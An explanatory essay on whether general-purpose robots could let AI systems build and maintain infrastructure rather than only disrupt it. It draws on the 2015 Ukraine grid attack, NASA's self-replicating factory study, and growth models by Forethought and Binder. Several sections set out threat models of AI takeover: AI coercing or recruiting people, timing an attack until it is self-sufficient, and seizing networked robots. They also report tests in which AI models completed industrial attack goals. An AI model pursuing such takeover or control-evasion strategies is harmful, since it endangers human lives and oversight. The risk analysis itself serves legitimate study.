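# When could general-purpose robots let AI systems build and maintain, and not only disrupt? Forecasts and evidence

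## Why remote control gives more power to disrupt than to build

AI systems are software, so they can change the physical world only through machines that accept their commands. Much equipment can now be moved or switched by commands sent over a network, which is called remote actuation. A program can open a circuit breaker or stop a pump in another country, but it cannot install a new pump there, because that takes someone at the site with tools and a spare. General-purpose robots, which their makers intend to do many different physical tasks without new engineering for each one, may eventually do such work, though researchers on AI risk disagree about when. Until then, an AI system that did severe enough damage to human society would also harm the power stations and repair crews that keep the AI running.

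### The Ukrainian outage of 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, human attackers remotely switched off part of Ukraine's electricity supply. They hit three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The US government attributes the operation to the Russian state. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, the attackers disconnected 30 substations, cutting power to 80,000 customers, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an analysis by SANS, a US security training firm. Kessler (2016), in *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine*, called the outage the first publicly acknowledged power cut to result from a cyberattack.

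The attackers had disabled much of the equipment that let operators run the substations from their control rooms, so the companies restored power by sending staff to the sites to close the breakers by hand. The substations happened to have manual controls from Soviet times, which the crews could use. Every customer had power again within three to six hours. E&E News quoted Suzanne Spaulding of the US Department of Homeland Security, who credited "the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go".

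The power cut was small for a country of more than 40 million people, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, rated its effect on Ukraine's power system as low. The damage to the companies lasted longer than the power cut. The attackers had left computers and some of the communication devices at substations unusable, and two months later, according to CISA, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

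Disruption means stopping, degrading or damaging a working system. An outsider can often do this through controls the owners installed for their own use. Construction means making, installing, maintaining or repairing physical things, including the machines that make other machines. The gap is the difference between what an AI system could disrupt and what it could construct without people doing the physical work.

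Closing a breaker counts as construction here, even though the crews added nothing new to the grid. Operators could normally open and close the breakers from a desk with equal ease. The asymmetry between disrupting and restoring appeared once the remote link was lost, because commands no longer worked and crews had to close the breakers by hand. Ordinary wear has the same effect more slowly. When a bearing seizes or a cable corrodes, software can no longer run the machine until somebody replaces the part. A production system without repair therefore shrinks even if nobody attacks it.

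The way engineers equip a plant widens the difference. They fit motors and switches for the actions operators need every day, and they always include a way to stop. They rarely fit a motor for replacing a cracked pipe, which may happen once in ten years and in a place nobody can predict. Software can also break equipment that it can't repair. In an experiment made public in 2007, Kessler recounts, Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator with a simulated cyberattack, and no further commands would have rebuilt it. A second attack on Ukraine's grid, in December 2016, cut about a fifth of Kyiv's night-time consumption for just over an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had hoped to damage equipment so that the effects would last weeks or months. The length of a disruption depends largely on how much construction the recovery needs and who is available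 to do it.

The supply of human labor is also limited. SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand, as the Ukrainians did. Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's emergency response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual operation is harder for a company with staff across several states than for one in a small region.

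### What a general-purpose robot would add

Factories have used robots for decades, but the usual industrial robot gives software little ability to do physical work elsewhere. It is a single arm, fixed to the factory floor, that repeats a motion engineers programmed, such as welding one seam on a car door. It performs well because engineers have arranged everything around it so that each door arrives in the same position, and they reprogram it when the product changes. Even if somebody moved the arm to a flooded substation, it would be useless, because no program exists for the conditions there.

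A general-purpose robot has to handle changing tasks in surroundings that haven't been arranged for it. It needs sensors, a way to reach the work, hands or tools that suit many objects, and control software that can turn an instruction into movements in an unfamiliar scene. The best-known kind is the humanoid, which has a torso, two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Its shape is useful partly because stairs, ladders and spanners already fit human bodies.

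Machines range from fixed to general-purpose, and in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how far industry will move towards general-purpose ones. Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, places self-driving cars in the middle because they handle a wide range of situations but can only drive. She expects the many less common physical jobs to need general-purpose robots. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots, expects specialised machines to stay cheaper and easier to repair for most work, with a person alongside to carry parts and deal with breakdowns. He pictures machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person doing the rest.

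A factory owner can hire people to do that remaining work for a modest wage bill, but without people, a line that needs a human once a day stops on the first day. A country could therefore install a great many fixed robots and barely narrow the gap between AI's power to disrupt and its power to build.

### The argument from dependence

Several writers see this as a reason to think that AI systems could not safely eliminate humanity, at least for some time.

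1. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and replacement parts.
2. Power plants, mines, chip factories and repair crews supply those things.
3. People do much of the physical work in every one of these, and existing machines could not take it over.
4. An attack that killed or disabled most people, or that wrecked the economy which feeds them, would end that work.
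5. The AI systems behind the attack would then run down along with everything else.
6. An AI system whose aims require it to keep running therefore has a reason to avoid such an attack until robots can replace the people.

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith discusses AI's power both to disrupt and to build, and uses farming as his example of disruption. Nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of that software before long. If it stopped working, for instance because of a malicious update, he thinks people would begin to starve within weeks. This scenario requires no robots, but Smith gives no calculation for it, and the outcome would depend a good deal on stored grain and the time of year.

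In Smith's account, building is much more demanding than disrupting. To do without people, an AI system would need to control a fully automated chain, from mining and refining through chip factories and data centres to making robots. Smith calls current robotics "fairly rudimentary" and expects AI to need humans to act for it in the physical world for years to come.

Smith also notes that no company has a monopoly on AI, so if one system sabotaged the tractors in the farm scenario, people could probably ask another to repair the code. This limits disruption by software alone, because other software may be able to repair the damage as long as no hardware has failed and the machines still accept updates. Smith grants that AI systems might collude or lock people out, and he worries that by then too few human programmers will be left to make the repairs themselves.

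The far end of Smith's chain is a self-sufficient AI population. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defined this as a set of AI systems, together with their physical infrastructure, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Data centres might run for a while on what people had left behind, but to last indefinitely, the systems would have to repair their power supply and buildings. To keep multiplying, they would eventually need new chips, made from quartz that robots had mined. Better software could delay that need by fitting more copies onto the same hardware, but Cotra thought such gains would run out.

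Cotra's definition depends on what people have actually built and put to work. An AI system that could run every plant in the world would not meet it if humans still built and maintained the power stations. She regards this as an advantage because she expects companies to automate quickly once they can, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. She also expects a period when people still do odd jobs and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. She does not assume that robots are the only way to meet the definition. Advanced AI might instead develop tiny self-replicating machines modeled on biology, though Lee thinks that could take decades.

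In her conversation with Lee, Cotra says self-sufficiency "seems like a requirement" for AI systems to carry out the full extinction of humanity, since otherwise they would bring themselves down too. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like somebody to do a proper count. She and Lee differ by decades on when that number might reach zero.

A researcher at RAND, a US policy research institute, reached a similar condition by a different argument. Writing in Scientific American, he listed four things an AI system would need in order to wipe out humanity: the objective itself, control over the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden long enough, and the ability to keep running without human support. He included the last because, even after society had begun to collapse, the system would have to take further action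 to kill the survivors, and it could not do so without electricity. This argument holds whatever the system wants, because it assumes only that the system must keep operating to finish the task, not that it values its own survival.

### Where the argument stops

Neither version limits the possible harm. The attackers in Ukraine did not need to know how to rebuild a substation, and neither would an AI system. If Smith's tractors stopped for one harvest, very many people could die, even if the system responsible failed soon afterwards for lack of electricity.

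The sixth step also depends on the system valuing its own continued operation and judging its prospects correctly. Some systems might have an objective that is complete after a single task, so running down afterwards would not matter to them. Others might overestimate the robots available to them. Sometimes the motive would be a person's, as in Smith's greatest fear, an engineered pandemic that a human terrorist starts with the help of AI. What the AI system depends on would not affect that person's decision. The argument also does not rule out disruption from an update that is faulty by accident.

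An AI system that needs people does not have to leave them in charge. Cotra herself allows in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control of it while humans still did key physical tasks for them, possibly under coercion or on detailed instructions from the AI. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND analysis, similarly argues that loss of control can come first and extinction can follow by any means and over any length of time. Its example of lost control is the Netherlands, which gave up resisting an invader after about 1,150 deaths in a population of 9 million.

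The Dutch case supports half of the claim, that a small number of deaths can make a country submit. But the invader had an army in the Netherlands. An AI system without robots has no soldiers, so it would have to find people willing to enforce its orders, or rule by the threat of disruption alone. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that it could find them, since AI systems can earn money and recruit human allies without having bodies. If he is right, dependence on human labour is a reason to think any full extinction would come late in the sequence of events, but it is very little evidence about whether people would still be in control by then.

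### Robots add to both sides

Every robot that can do repairs adds to what AI systems could build and, if it is on a network, to what they could disrupt. Karnofsky expects companies to connect AI to large numbers of robots simply because it is profitable, which would give any AI system that turned against people access to those machines.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen built a mock manufacturing plant in a Virginia laboratory and gave AI models eight attack goals. The models achieved all eight, and in the last test they took control of a robotic arm and moved it. The plant was isolated from the outside world, and the models had to wait for human approval before any physical action. The test involved one arm in a laboratory, not a fleet of robots, but it does show that someone other than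 its owner may be able to command a robot, as with other equipment.

Unlike that arm, a mobile fleet could reach equipment that isn't connected to a network. The hand-operated controls in Ukraine were safe from the attackers because no network led to them, but a robot that could walk up to a switch and throw it would remove that protection. If a utility had replaced its repair crews with networked robots, a single attack could also disable both the grid and the robots needed to repair it.

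Disruption is getting easier even without robots. In May 2026, a model completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for the first time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two newer models had taken over a better-protected mock company network in every completed run, with no human defenders present.

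As robots improve, the gap between the power to disrupt and the power to build can stay the same or even widen, because better robots can increase both. Seizing a fleet of robots would add lasting power to build only if the robots could also keep themselves running. Stopping a power station may take a few minutes of access to a few machines, while keeping one running takes working robots year after year and spare parts for both the station and the robots.

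## What production needs to keep running and growing without people

A robot that replaces the bearings in a power station will eventually need new bearings itself. Another machine has to make them, from steel that still other machines have smelted, and all of those machines wear out too. A production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and labour that it can supply itself. A system with full closure could keep running without any outside suppliers, including human workers.

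### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

People once doubted that a machine could build a copy of itself, because it would need a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself without needing an endless series of descriptions. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine he imagined, which has an arm and a tape of instructions and sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back any that aren't the one the tape specifies next, and joins the right ones together. Once the new machine is complete, the old one copies its tape onto the blank tape inside the new machine and switches the new machine on. The tape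 does not have to describe itself, because the machine follows it as instructions while building and then copies it mechanically.

Von Neumann thought this design too informal to convince a determined sceptic. He then developed a mathematical version, a grid of cells that each have 29 possible states and respond only to their neighbours. In this version he could prove that a pattern of cells can construct any pattern of a specified kind, including a copy of itself.

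Von Neumann's proof shows that self-copying is logically possible, but it assumes a ready supply of finished parts. He recognized that copying becomes trivial if those parts are complex enough. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting the last fuse into another robot. A factory where robots assemble robots from delivered motors and circuit boards does more of the work, but it still depends on complex parts made elsewhere. The team's development milestones therefore begin with a system that can duplicate itself from parts and subassemblies, followed by systems that do so from feedstock such as bars and plates, and then from raw materials alone.

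### NASA's lunar factory

The team met at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980 to work out what a self-copying factory would need. Its members proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, which would mine lunar soil and build more of itself. They considered the factory closed if its output covered everything it was made of and consumed. To check parts closure, an engineer would list every part of every machine and ask whether the factory could make it. The team also set three broader requirements.

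- Matter closure: the system can work materials in all the ways its own construction requires.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough energy, in the right form, to power that construction.
- Information closure: it can command and control the whole process. A factory that relied on human supervisors on Earth would have only partial information closure.

Besides being able to make each part, the factory has to make enough of them, which the team called quantitative closure, and make them fast enough, which it called throughput closure.

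Adding a machine to make a missing part tends to create more missing parts, because the machine has parts of its own. According to the team, the list of parts grows forever if each part requires on average more than one new part to produce it, and is finite if the average is below one. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each brings in *m* new kinds on average. The total is then 1,000 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …), or 1,000/(1 − *m*). This is 2,000 kinds when *m* is 0.5 and 10,000 when it is 0.9. Designers can lower *m* by using the same few motors and fasteners everywhere.

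The last few per cent of closure also required the most raw material in the team's calculations. A factory would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product to get all 84 chemical elements in the American industrial mix. A design using only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms. Yet every mix the team considered passed 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth.

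### Why 95 per cent by mass can still mean full dependence

Space engineers call these imports "vitamin parts". Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which did not involve self-copying, found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. The remainder was light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites the biological precedent that humans reproduce even though they cannot make vitamin C.

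Measuring closure by mass makes sense for a lunar base because rockets have to lift every kilogram brought from Earth. At 96 per cent closure, only 4 per cent of the material has to come from Earth. But closure by mass is almost no guide to whether a factory can continue once its supplier has gone. A 60-kilogram robot that lacks one five-gram chip is more than 99.99 per cent complete by mass, but it does not work. Once the stock of chips runs out, the factory cannot produce working robots, however much of the rest it can make.

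Chips are usually first on the list of vitamins because the equipment that makes them is so much heavier than they are. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs several tons, about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips inside it. It makes sense for a small colony to leave that equipment on Earth, but an AI system that had lost its human suppliers would need it, along with whatever makes and repairs it. Precision bearings are easy to overlook because they are mostly steel and hardly show in an account of materials, but they are hard to shape accurately.

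Human industry has come close to closure in places. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, turned iron ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations into finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100 per cent closure in making and assembling car parts, though this is a smaller achievement than closure for the machine tools that made the cars. As an example of closure that includes the means of production, they cite all the factories in the United States taken together, which must be able to produce more factories because the existing ones were made that way.

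One objection is that those factories are full of people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system which makes all its own structure counts as self-replicating even if humans steer it. This definition is reasonable, but it leaves out the labour that a system without people would have to replace. The NASA team suspected that a lunar factory might be uneconomical without a few humans on site to deal with unforeseen problems, and did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. Size matters because an economy too small to include a chip industry cannot make all its own parts, however well its robots work.

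### Running, replacing and expanding

Keeping existing plant running is the least demanding level of self-supply. Robots at a power station would have to operate it, clear blockages and fit spares from the storeroom, which they could do without a factory until the spares ran out. To replace what wears out, the system must make spares and robots at least as fast as they fail, which already requires nearly the whole supply chain back to the mine. To expand, it must also have capacity left over to build new plant. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would eventually have to expand, since her definition includes a growing AI population.

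A fleet of *N* robots with a service life of *L* years needs *N*/*L* new robots a year just to keep its size. For 100 million robots that last five years, that is 20 million a year. It would be 10 million if they lasted ten years and 50 million if they lasted two. With a five-year life, doubling the fleet within one year would take 120 million new robots, 100 million to expand it and 20 million to replace those that wear out.

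The same calculation shows that any fixed rate of production limits the size of the fleet. Factories that make 5 million robots a year, each lasting five years, can never support more than 25 million of them. The formula also assumes that the robots' ages are evenly spread. A fleet built all at once would need few replacements for several years and then a huge number at about the same time, so a young fleet can look much closer to self-sufficiency than it is.

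Replacing robots uses up labour too. Suppose building one robot takes a year of one robot's time, counting all the work from mining onwards. A fleet with a five-year service life would then spend a fifth of its labour on replacing itself. With a one-year life it would spend all of it, leaving no labour to run the power stations. In a conversation with Cotra about durability, Lee thinks a robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week would not be economically viable. He adds that an AI system needing only a thousand bodies could cope with weekly breakdowns by repairing or replacing them, but not at the scale he thinks necessary.

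If the fleet of 100 million robots could not make vitamin parts such as chips, but had 40 million sets of chips in store, it could replace its losses for two years. It would then shrink by 20 million robots a year, and the last robot would stop working five years later.

Present-day economies also devote little of their output to growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and that most reinvestment replaces worn-out equipment. He expects this to change once machines can supply the labour, because extra factories would then have workers. His calculation that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year depends on this change.

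### If people must still do one task in 20

Machines may not take over every task. Binder thinks this would limit growth less than it seems to, because displaced workers can move to the tasks that remain. If 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks and machines take over 19 of them, the 95 displaced workers can join the five on the last task. That task then has 20 times as many workers, so total output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. In general, if people must still do a share *s* of the original work, labour limits output to 1/*s* times its original level.

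Lee gave a reason to doubt this kind of argument in his conversation with Cotra, which came out before Binder's essay. He expects people to keep doing the last 1 per cent of the work, and he thinks that work is spread across the world. People have to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and get through crawl spaces to connect them. If the economy needs something from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine, ready to do what the robots can't.

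By Binder's formula, a leftover of 1 per cent would allow 100-fold growth, so the two men differ about whether the leftover work can be pooled. If 1,000 sites have ten workers each and 99 per cent of the work is automated, the rest would occupy 100 people. If the sites can schedule that work, a travelling crew of 100, plus some extra to allow for travel time, can cover them all. If it comes up without warning and the site stops until somebody deals with it, every site needs a person on standby. That requires 1,000 people, who are idle 90 per cent of the time. The original 10,000 workers could then staff 10,000 sites, which limits growth to tenfold. Sites that run day and night would need several shifts, which lowers the limit further.

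Binder's argument therefore assumes that people can travel or move to the work, that they can learn it, and that growth is slow enough to give them time. Some of this is plausible in the boom he describes, when he expects people might crowd into factories for the wages. The number of people needed on standby also depends on how the economy expands. Opening ten mines probably requires ten times as many as opening one, but making one mine ten times larger may not.

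Lee's argument assumes that the awkward tasks stay as they are, but he grants that reliable robots with poor hands could do most work if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Binder similarly argues that tools could be mounted on a robot's arm, so it wouldn't need fingers. A telephone pole is harder to redesign than a new factory, but a company laying new cable could put the cable's joints where a robot can reach them.

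Binder also thinks that people will probably find a way to automate the leftover tasks before growth reaches the 20-fold limit, which is a little over four doublings. This reply depends on new technology arriving during those doublings, while his estimate of the growth rate assumes no new technology. The two claims are compatible because he expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings. But the reply is a forecast about research, and the production data cannot support it.

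Binder asks how far an economy that still has people can grow before it runs out of them. If machines can do all but one task in 20, his answer might well be 20-fold. Without people, production stops altogether because nothing can do the remaining task. His argument is a reason to expect very rapid growth before machines can do everything, but it isn't evidence that they could manage alone at that point.

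### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks it quite possible that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people use without having recorded it. In the NASA team's terms, the industry would have lost information closure even though all its equipment was intact.

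Freitas and Merkle are more optimistic about information. They cite computer viruses as proof that artificial systems can have complete information closure, and they note that a self-copying system's description can be surprisingly short, often under a million bits. But a virus copies itself onto computers that people have built and keep running. It does not contain the knowledge of how to make a computer, which Lee's missing engineers took with them.

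Cotra replies that companies will have used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach AI systems this tacit knowledge before any such disappearance, because automating what the Taiwanese worker does is profitable. Cotra also argues that future systems may learn so well that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by experiment.

The first reply depends on companies having enough incentive to automate. Lee doubts that removing the staff would make an existing chip factory much faster. He guesses that most of its routine tasks are already automated and that people are there to fix machines that go wrong. Cotra answers that the profit lies in building more factories, since demand from AI companies is straining TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips. That seems right for chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, asked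 about the many suppliers further up the chain, where a company has less to gain from training a model on each obscure process. Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to cover most of these cases, so her argument for the less profitable parts of the chain relies on the second reply.

The strength of the second reply depends on how quickly AI systems could relearn lost skills. Systems that learn by trial and error need working computers and power while they learn, so they would have to restart chip production before the existing chips and spares ran out. If relearning took two years, a modest stockpile might be enough. If it took the decades that Lee considers possible for humans, the computers would fail before the systems finished learning. Neither of them has evidence on how fast a future AI system could recover a lost industrial skill, and the thought experiment is harsher than most real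 transitions, in which engineers would still be there to train the system.

### How many people would still be needed

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks less demanding ones will matter more directly for policy. She would track how many people a given population of AI systems still needs, and whether they must be experts or could be anyone who follows instructions. In her example, a thousand people do unskilled physical work, wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which the AI directs them, while millions of robots do the rest.

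Lee accepts that something like this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he rejects the number. Because the sites are so scattered, he first says tens of millions of people, then allows that it could be millions or hundreds of millions. The count Cotra wants would have to be based on where the work is done as well as how many hours it takes, as the 1,000 sites show.

The number of people needed to keep an AI system running affects how it could come to hold power. Cotra points out that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. An AI system that needs 50 million people spread over every continent has to maintain something like a functioning society and is vulnerable to strikes.

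### People directed by AI

The earpieces in Cotra's example are a form of AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under detailed instructions from an AI system. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, describes as rough, treats this as the first stage of a rapid industrial expansion, before fully automated factories. This stage could start sooner because it needs better AI but not better robots. Workers would wear sensors, perhaps just a phone with a camera and microphone, and the AI would advise each of them in real time. It could also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and could co-ordinate many people on one complicated project.

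Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 | People leave desk jobs that AI has taken over |

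The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. Multiplying assumes that the factors are independent, but they may overlap, since a top firm is probably productive partly because it employs good workers and owns good machines. Advice through an earpiece would not supply those machines. Doubling the number of manual workers would also double output only if tools and sites doubled too. With more cautious factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.5, the gain is 4.5-fold. Forethought allows that the gain could also exceed its estimate, since AI might make people more productive than today's best workers.

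Whatever its size, this is a one-time gain. It also does not change the gap between disruption and construction, because people still do the physical work. It could reduce the dependence on experts if the AI had the knowledge and needed people only for manual work. It might also reduce the number of people needed, but by less than the headline figure, because only the factors of 2 and 3 raise output per worker, sixfold in total, while the last factor adds workers. If an AI population needed 30 million people for physical work, a sixfold gain would reduce that to 5 million, provided the work could be pooled.

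Lee hopes that people would refuse to live this way. Forethought expects the pace to depend on regulation and on how well workers adapt. It expects the gains to run out once people are working about as efficiently as they can, and further demand for physical labour to shift to robots that can replace them.

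## Models of how fast robots that build robots could multiply

Two models estimate how quickly an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Both assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies, so they give evidence only about how long robots and factories would then take to double in number, not about when robots will get that good. Forethought's note, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, makes two short estimates from a handful of figures. Binder starts from government accounts of what every American industry buys and owns, and gives the full calculation in a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Both models produce a doubling time of roughly a year.

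In support of the shared assumption, Binder says he thinks an AI system that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, because doing all of them already demands spatial reasoning and real-time control. He adds that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work under competent control. But he says this was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. The examples don't show that machines can do such work as quickly or cheaply as a person on the spot.

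### Comparing what factories cost with what they add

Forethought's first estimate is the time a country's factories would take to produce as much value as they themselves are worth:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

Physical capital means buildings and machines. Value added is a factory's sales minus what it paid for materials and other supplies. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion a year could pay for a second factory in one year, and one that adds $0.5 billion a year would need two years. Forethought's summary table inverts the fraction, but its worked examples use it correctly.

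For US manufacturing in 2022, Forethought divides $5.4 trillion of capital by $2.6 trillion of value added, which gives about 2.1 years. Both figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and appear in billions in the note. That can't be right, because the BEA data that Binder uses put the equipment and structures of all private industry at about $27 trillion. The error doesn't affect the ratio.

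That figure applies if each new factory sits idle until the whole stock has doubled. If new factories start producing as soon as they are ready, growth compounds at a rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the doubling time falls to ln 2/0.48, or about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out every year, the growth rate would fall to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores labour costs, which are very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. Forethought expects robots to cost less than this labour, and thinks running factories day and night would more than make up the difference. It then assumes that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to a year or less. This last step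 accounts for most of the reduction from two years, and it rests on the same guesses about worker and company productivity that Forethought used for AI-directed human labour.

The ratio also leaves out much physical detail. US manufacturing includes medicines and breakfast cereal, and a cereal plant can't switch to making machine tools. The $5.4 trillion excludes the capital of the mines, power stations and building firms that supply the factories, which would have to double as well.

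### A robot that earns its own price

The second estimate divides the cost of a humanoid robot by the value of the work it does in a year. The note's table inverts this formula too. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work three times the hours and be twice as productive per hour as the average worker. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

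Forethought thinks a doubling time of five months is too short, for two reasons. First, a robot's price today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves within a year, and that part of the price would be ten times higher. Second, a new factory normally takes one to two years to build, and doubling every five months would require building it in weeks.

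Forethought judges that neither problem matters much once the doubling time reaches two years. The arithmetic roughly supports this. A robot does $480,000 of work in two years. Even if its whole $100,000 price were factory cost, a two-year payback would multiply that by five, to $500,000. Forethought therefore moves its estimate to between one and two years, then halves it, assuming that half the cost of a robot now pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free. It gives this method less weight than the first. Its summaries also differ, with "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

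Earning the price of a robot is different from building one. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, yet his automated economy takes about a year to double. Robots are a small part of what that economy has to copy, which also includes machine tools, buildings and power stations. Forethought also assumes in its $240,000 figure that manual work keeps its present wage while millions of robots compete for it.

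Past growth is a rough guide to how fast robots could multiply. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two. Those industries were small enough to draw materials and workers from the rest of the economy, and an entire economy can't do that.

Forethought also expects doubling to speed up as robots get cheaper with experience. It extrapolates this trend until robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which gives a doubling time of a few hours in its middle case and less than a second in its aggressive case. Machines that have to be assembled from mined materials can't double in less than a second, so the method can't be reliable that far out. Forethought relies instead on a comparison with biology. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days,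 though robots, unlike these animals, need chip factories to reproduce.

### Von Neumann's growth model

Binder's method accounts for the missing mines and power stations by using an input-output table, which covers every industry. The table has a row for each product and a column for each industry, and each entry is the amount of that product the industry used. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 von Neumann published a way to calculate the fastest an economy described this way could grow if it reinvested everything.

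A made-up economy with two industries, steel mills and machine shops, shows how this works. The same kind of machine, including robots, can work in either.

| | To make 10 tonnes of steel a year | To make one machine a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | none | 5 tonnes |
| Machines needed | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an owner has 300 machines, 100 in the mills and 200 in the shops, and a tenth of them wear out each year. The mills make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the shops to build 200 machines. Thirty of those replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 170, a rate of 170/300, or about 0.57 a year. If new machines start work at once and the owner keeps the same split between mills and shops, the stock doubles in ln 2/0.57, or about 1.2 years.

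No other split makes the stock grow faster. With 150 machines in the mills, the shops could build only 150 machines a year, and some steel would go unused. With 30 in the mills, there would be steel for only 60 new machines a year. Half of those would be replacements, so the stock would grow by 10 per cent.

For many industries, the condition is *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*. Here *x* is the list of outputs, *A* the supplies used up per unit of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, *K* the capital each unit of output requires, and *g* the growth rate. The solution gives the highest possible *g* and the only mix of industries that can sustain it. Every industry in this mix grows at the same rate, so the capital stock and yearly output double in the same time.

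### An American economy without workers

Binder applies the method to US data for 2017, the latest year with detailed tables. His essay counts 402 industries, while the technical series uses the 398 that match a listed product and adds robots and data centres. Each robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it works around the clock. A server, with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and does the mental work of about 130 people. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

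These are the doubling times in years, converted from Binder's growth rates. Each row keeps the costs in the rows above it.

| Included in the calculation | Plants used as they are now | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
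| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Part of output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. His essay gives rounder figures, with output doubling about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvests half its output, it doubles every 20 months. The table's last row shows slower growth in two columns because it already includes the delays and the more expensive materials, and because it sets the share of output consumed with a standard economic formula for how people weigh present consumption against future growth.

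The essay also claims that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. In the technical series, however, that rise lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years when plants run round the clock. Growth would still be very fast, but robot prices and computing needs matter more than the essay suggests.

Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so Binder finds that more expensive ore does little harm. He treats copper most carefully. The ore mined today contains about 0.5 per cent copper, down from 2 per cent in 1900, and an economy ten times today's size would push that towards 0.15 per cent, where he thinks his cost estimates are probably no longer reliable. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. Oil is the more serious shortage, because building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the reserves.

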